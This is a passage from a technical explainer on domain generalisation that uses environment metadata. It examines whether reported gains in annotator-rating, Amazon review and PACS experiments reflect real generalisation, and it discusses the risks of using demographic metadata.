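For text, this can be as simple as writing a description of the environment next to the sentence. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which people rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Each annotator was an environment, with 12 attributes as metadata, including age, race, region, income, education, politics and gender. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on 59,235 ratings from 1,481 annotators and tested it on 1,419 ratings from 878 annotators.

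| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 49.1% |
| IRM | 48.1% |
| CORAL | 48.4% |
| GroupDRO | 49.1% |
| D3G | 54.2% |
| Environment-informed ERM | 90.5% |

D3G also uses metadata. It trains a separate output layer for each training environment and uses the metadata to weight the layers' predictions. There are only 40 ratings per annotator on average, so each layer has little data to learn from.

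### Were the annotators new?

A gain of 41 points is surprisingly large for a demographic profile. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether the test annotators also supplied training data, but every one of them had rated sentences in the training set. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same dataset has 60,654 ratings from 1,481 annotators. The training and test ratings add up to exactly 60,654, and the training set already includes all 1,481 annotators.

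The experiment thus measures how well a model predicts new ratings by annotators who are also in the training data, which is not domain generalisation. In this setting, a profile can identify an individual annotator. Even if each of the 12 attributes had only two values, there would be 4,096 possible profiles for 1,481 people, so many annotators probably had a unique profile.

Knowing who the annotator is clearly helps predict their ratings. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, report that always guessing an annotator's most frequent rating, without reading the sentence, is right 49.5% of the time, which matches pooled BERT. They also gave BERT two learned vectors for each annotator, one for the person and one summarising the person's ratings of other sentences. The table shows the results for test annotators seen in training and for new ones.

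| Input to BERT | Familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 47.1% | 43.9% |
| Text and both vectors | 64.6% | 37.9% |

The vectors raised accuracy by 17.5 points for familiar annotators and lowered it by 6 points for new ones. It is unsurprising that the gain disappeared, because a model has no ratings from which to learn a new person's vectors. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the score of 90.5%, because both models could identify the annotator and the other scored 64.6%. Zhu and colleagues do not investigate the remaining 26-point difference.

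In their experiments with frozen language models, adding profiles to a linear classifier raised accuracy by less than one point, while adding them to a small neural network raised it by 23 and 30 points with two different language models. A linear classifier can only use a profile to shift each rating's score by the same amount for every sentence. A neural network can learn how a particular person or a demographic group responds to particular content, and this result alone does not show which of the two it learned.

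Orlikowski and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five datasets, including this one, and gave it each annotator's age, gender, race and education. These attributes helped with annotators seen in training, mainly those whose combination of attributes was unique. An arbitrary identification number for each annotator helped much more, and adding the attributes to it made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the gains from the attributes were negligible. Zhu and colleagues used eight more attributes, so their profiles might contain more information that carries over to new annotators, but they did not test this.

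The bound does not guarantee such a gain either. It compares the best possible predictors, and building those requires knowing how the labels depend on every profile. A developer has to learn this from the training annotators, and if each has a different profile, the developer may not be able to tell from the data which attributes matter.

Annotators can disagree even without posterior drift. Zhu and colleagues take a disagreement of about 40% in this dataset as a sign of large drift. But if every annotator independently had a 60% chance of calling a sentence offensive, two annotators would disagree 48% of the time, and knowing who they were would not help predict their labels. The gains for familiar annotators are better evidence of drift, because they show that people differ in consistent ways.

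People with unusual opinions remain hard to predict even when a model has trained on some of their ratings. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets, with at least one rating from every annotator in the training data. Errors were larger for annotators who disagreed more with others, but not significantly larger for those with fewer ratings. Pooled training works worst for the annotators who disagree most, so they have the most to gain from a model that adapts to them.

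### New reviewers and new image styles

The Amazon experiment is a better test of generalisation, because none of its 1,334 test reviewers appeared in the training data. Zhu and colleagues trained a language model on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people to predict star ratings. The metadata for each review were 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% with pooled ERM to 73.4%. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

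The average gain is small, about the same as the standard deviation across pooled training runs (1.1 points). The metadata also improved results by 0.2 to 1.1 points in four comparisons with frozen language models. A reviewer's writing therefore seems to contain a little information about how that person assigns star ratings.

Zhu and colleagues chose PACS as a case with little or no posterior drift, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. They kept pretrained image models frozen, added a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", and trained a linear classifier. The table gives the average gain over pooled ERM in held-out styles, in percentage points.

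| Family of image models | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The largest models gained less than the smallest, as the theory predicts when metadata only compensate for the model's limitations, but the middle DINOv3 model gained the most. Nearly all of its gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. With only three training styles, the classifier could hardly have learned a general relation between descriptions and labels. The descriptions may instead have accounted for differences between the training styles that would otherwise have distorted the weights on the image features.

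### Unlabelled inputs as metadata

Like methods that use metadata, the original formulation of domain generalisation, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, gave the predictor information about the new environment. That information was the environment's input distribution, estimated from an unlabelled sample.

In the cytometry problem, suppose that lymphocytes have a reading of about 40 in one patient and other cells about 60, while in a second patient the readings are about 60 and 80. A reading of 60 alone could come from either kind of cell. If each patient has equal numbers of both kinds, the patients' average readings, which can be computed without labels, are about 50 and 70. A cell is then a lymphocyte if its reading is below its own patient's average.

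Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the input distribution determines the relation between inputs and labels, the best predictor of this kind does as well in almost every new environment as one designed for that environment. In the notation above, $R^*_{\text{info}} = R^*_{\text{full}}$. They note that manual sorting already relies on this condition, because the expert looks only at the unlabelled cells.

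Their algorithm measures similarity between two examples by multiplying two numbers, one for the similarity of the inputs and one for the similarity of the environments' input distributions:

$$\bar k\big((P_1, x_1), (P_2, x_2)\big) = k_P(P_1, P_2)\; k_X(x_1, x_2).$$

If two cells have a similarity of 0.8 and their patients have a similarity of 0.5, the product is 0.4. A labelled cell therefore influences the prediction more when it comes from a patient whose cells are distributed like the new patient's. According to *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023), the guarantee for this approach requires many training environments and a large sample from each.

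A model cannot infer the environment from the inputs when environments have the same inputs but different labels. For example, if researchers assign sentences to annotators at random, the sentences contain no information about the annotator, so the model needs the annotator's profile or past ratings. Amazon reviewers write their own texts, so those texts can contain information about the reviewer.

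Many test-time adaptation methods update the trained model, but Blanchard and colleagues' approach leaves it unchanged and gives it a summary of the unlabelled inputs. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* compares this to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from labelled examples in its prompt, though here the examples are unlabelled. In the Amazon experiment, the 20 reviews serve as these examples.

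In a 2022 study of ten datasets, cited by Zhu and colleagues, methods that used unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ERM baselines.

### Metadata can be a shortcut too

Environment-informed ERM is still pooled ERM, with metadata added to the input. If the relation between the metadata and the label changes, the metadata are a spurious feature like any other. In the earlier X-ray example, giving the model the hospital's name would make it easier to learn the shortcut of diagnosing patients by hospital.

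The theory rules out such changes by assuming that new environments come from the same population as the training environments. In the example of the two annotator groups, a profile points to the right group 80% of the time. If this fell to 30% in a new country, a model that relied on profiles would be wrong 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one that ignored them.

Using demographic metadata also risks making the model treat people differently according to race or gender. Lowmanstone and colleagues avoid such data for this kind of reason and predict from each person's past ratings instead. That requires labelled data from everyone the model serves, which is unavailable in domain generalisation.

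A developer can test whether metadata help by holding out whole environments, as in the Amazon experiment, and comparing models trained with and without the metadata. It is harder to tell which of the two regimes a problem falls into. When several annotators rate the same sentences, their ratings can show whether the best label depends on the person. But hospitals seldom diagnose the same patients, so two hospitals' diagnoses may differ because their standards differ or because their patients differ in ways the X-rays do not show.
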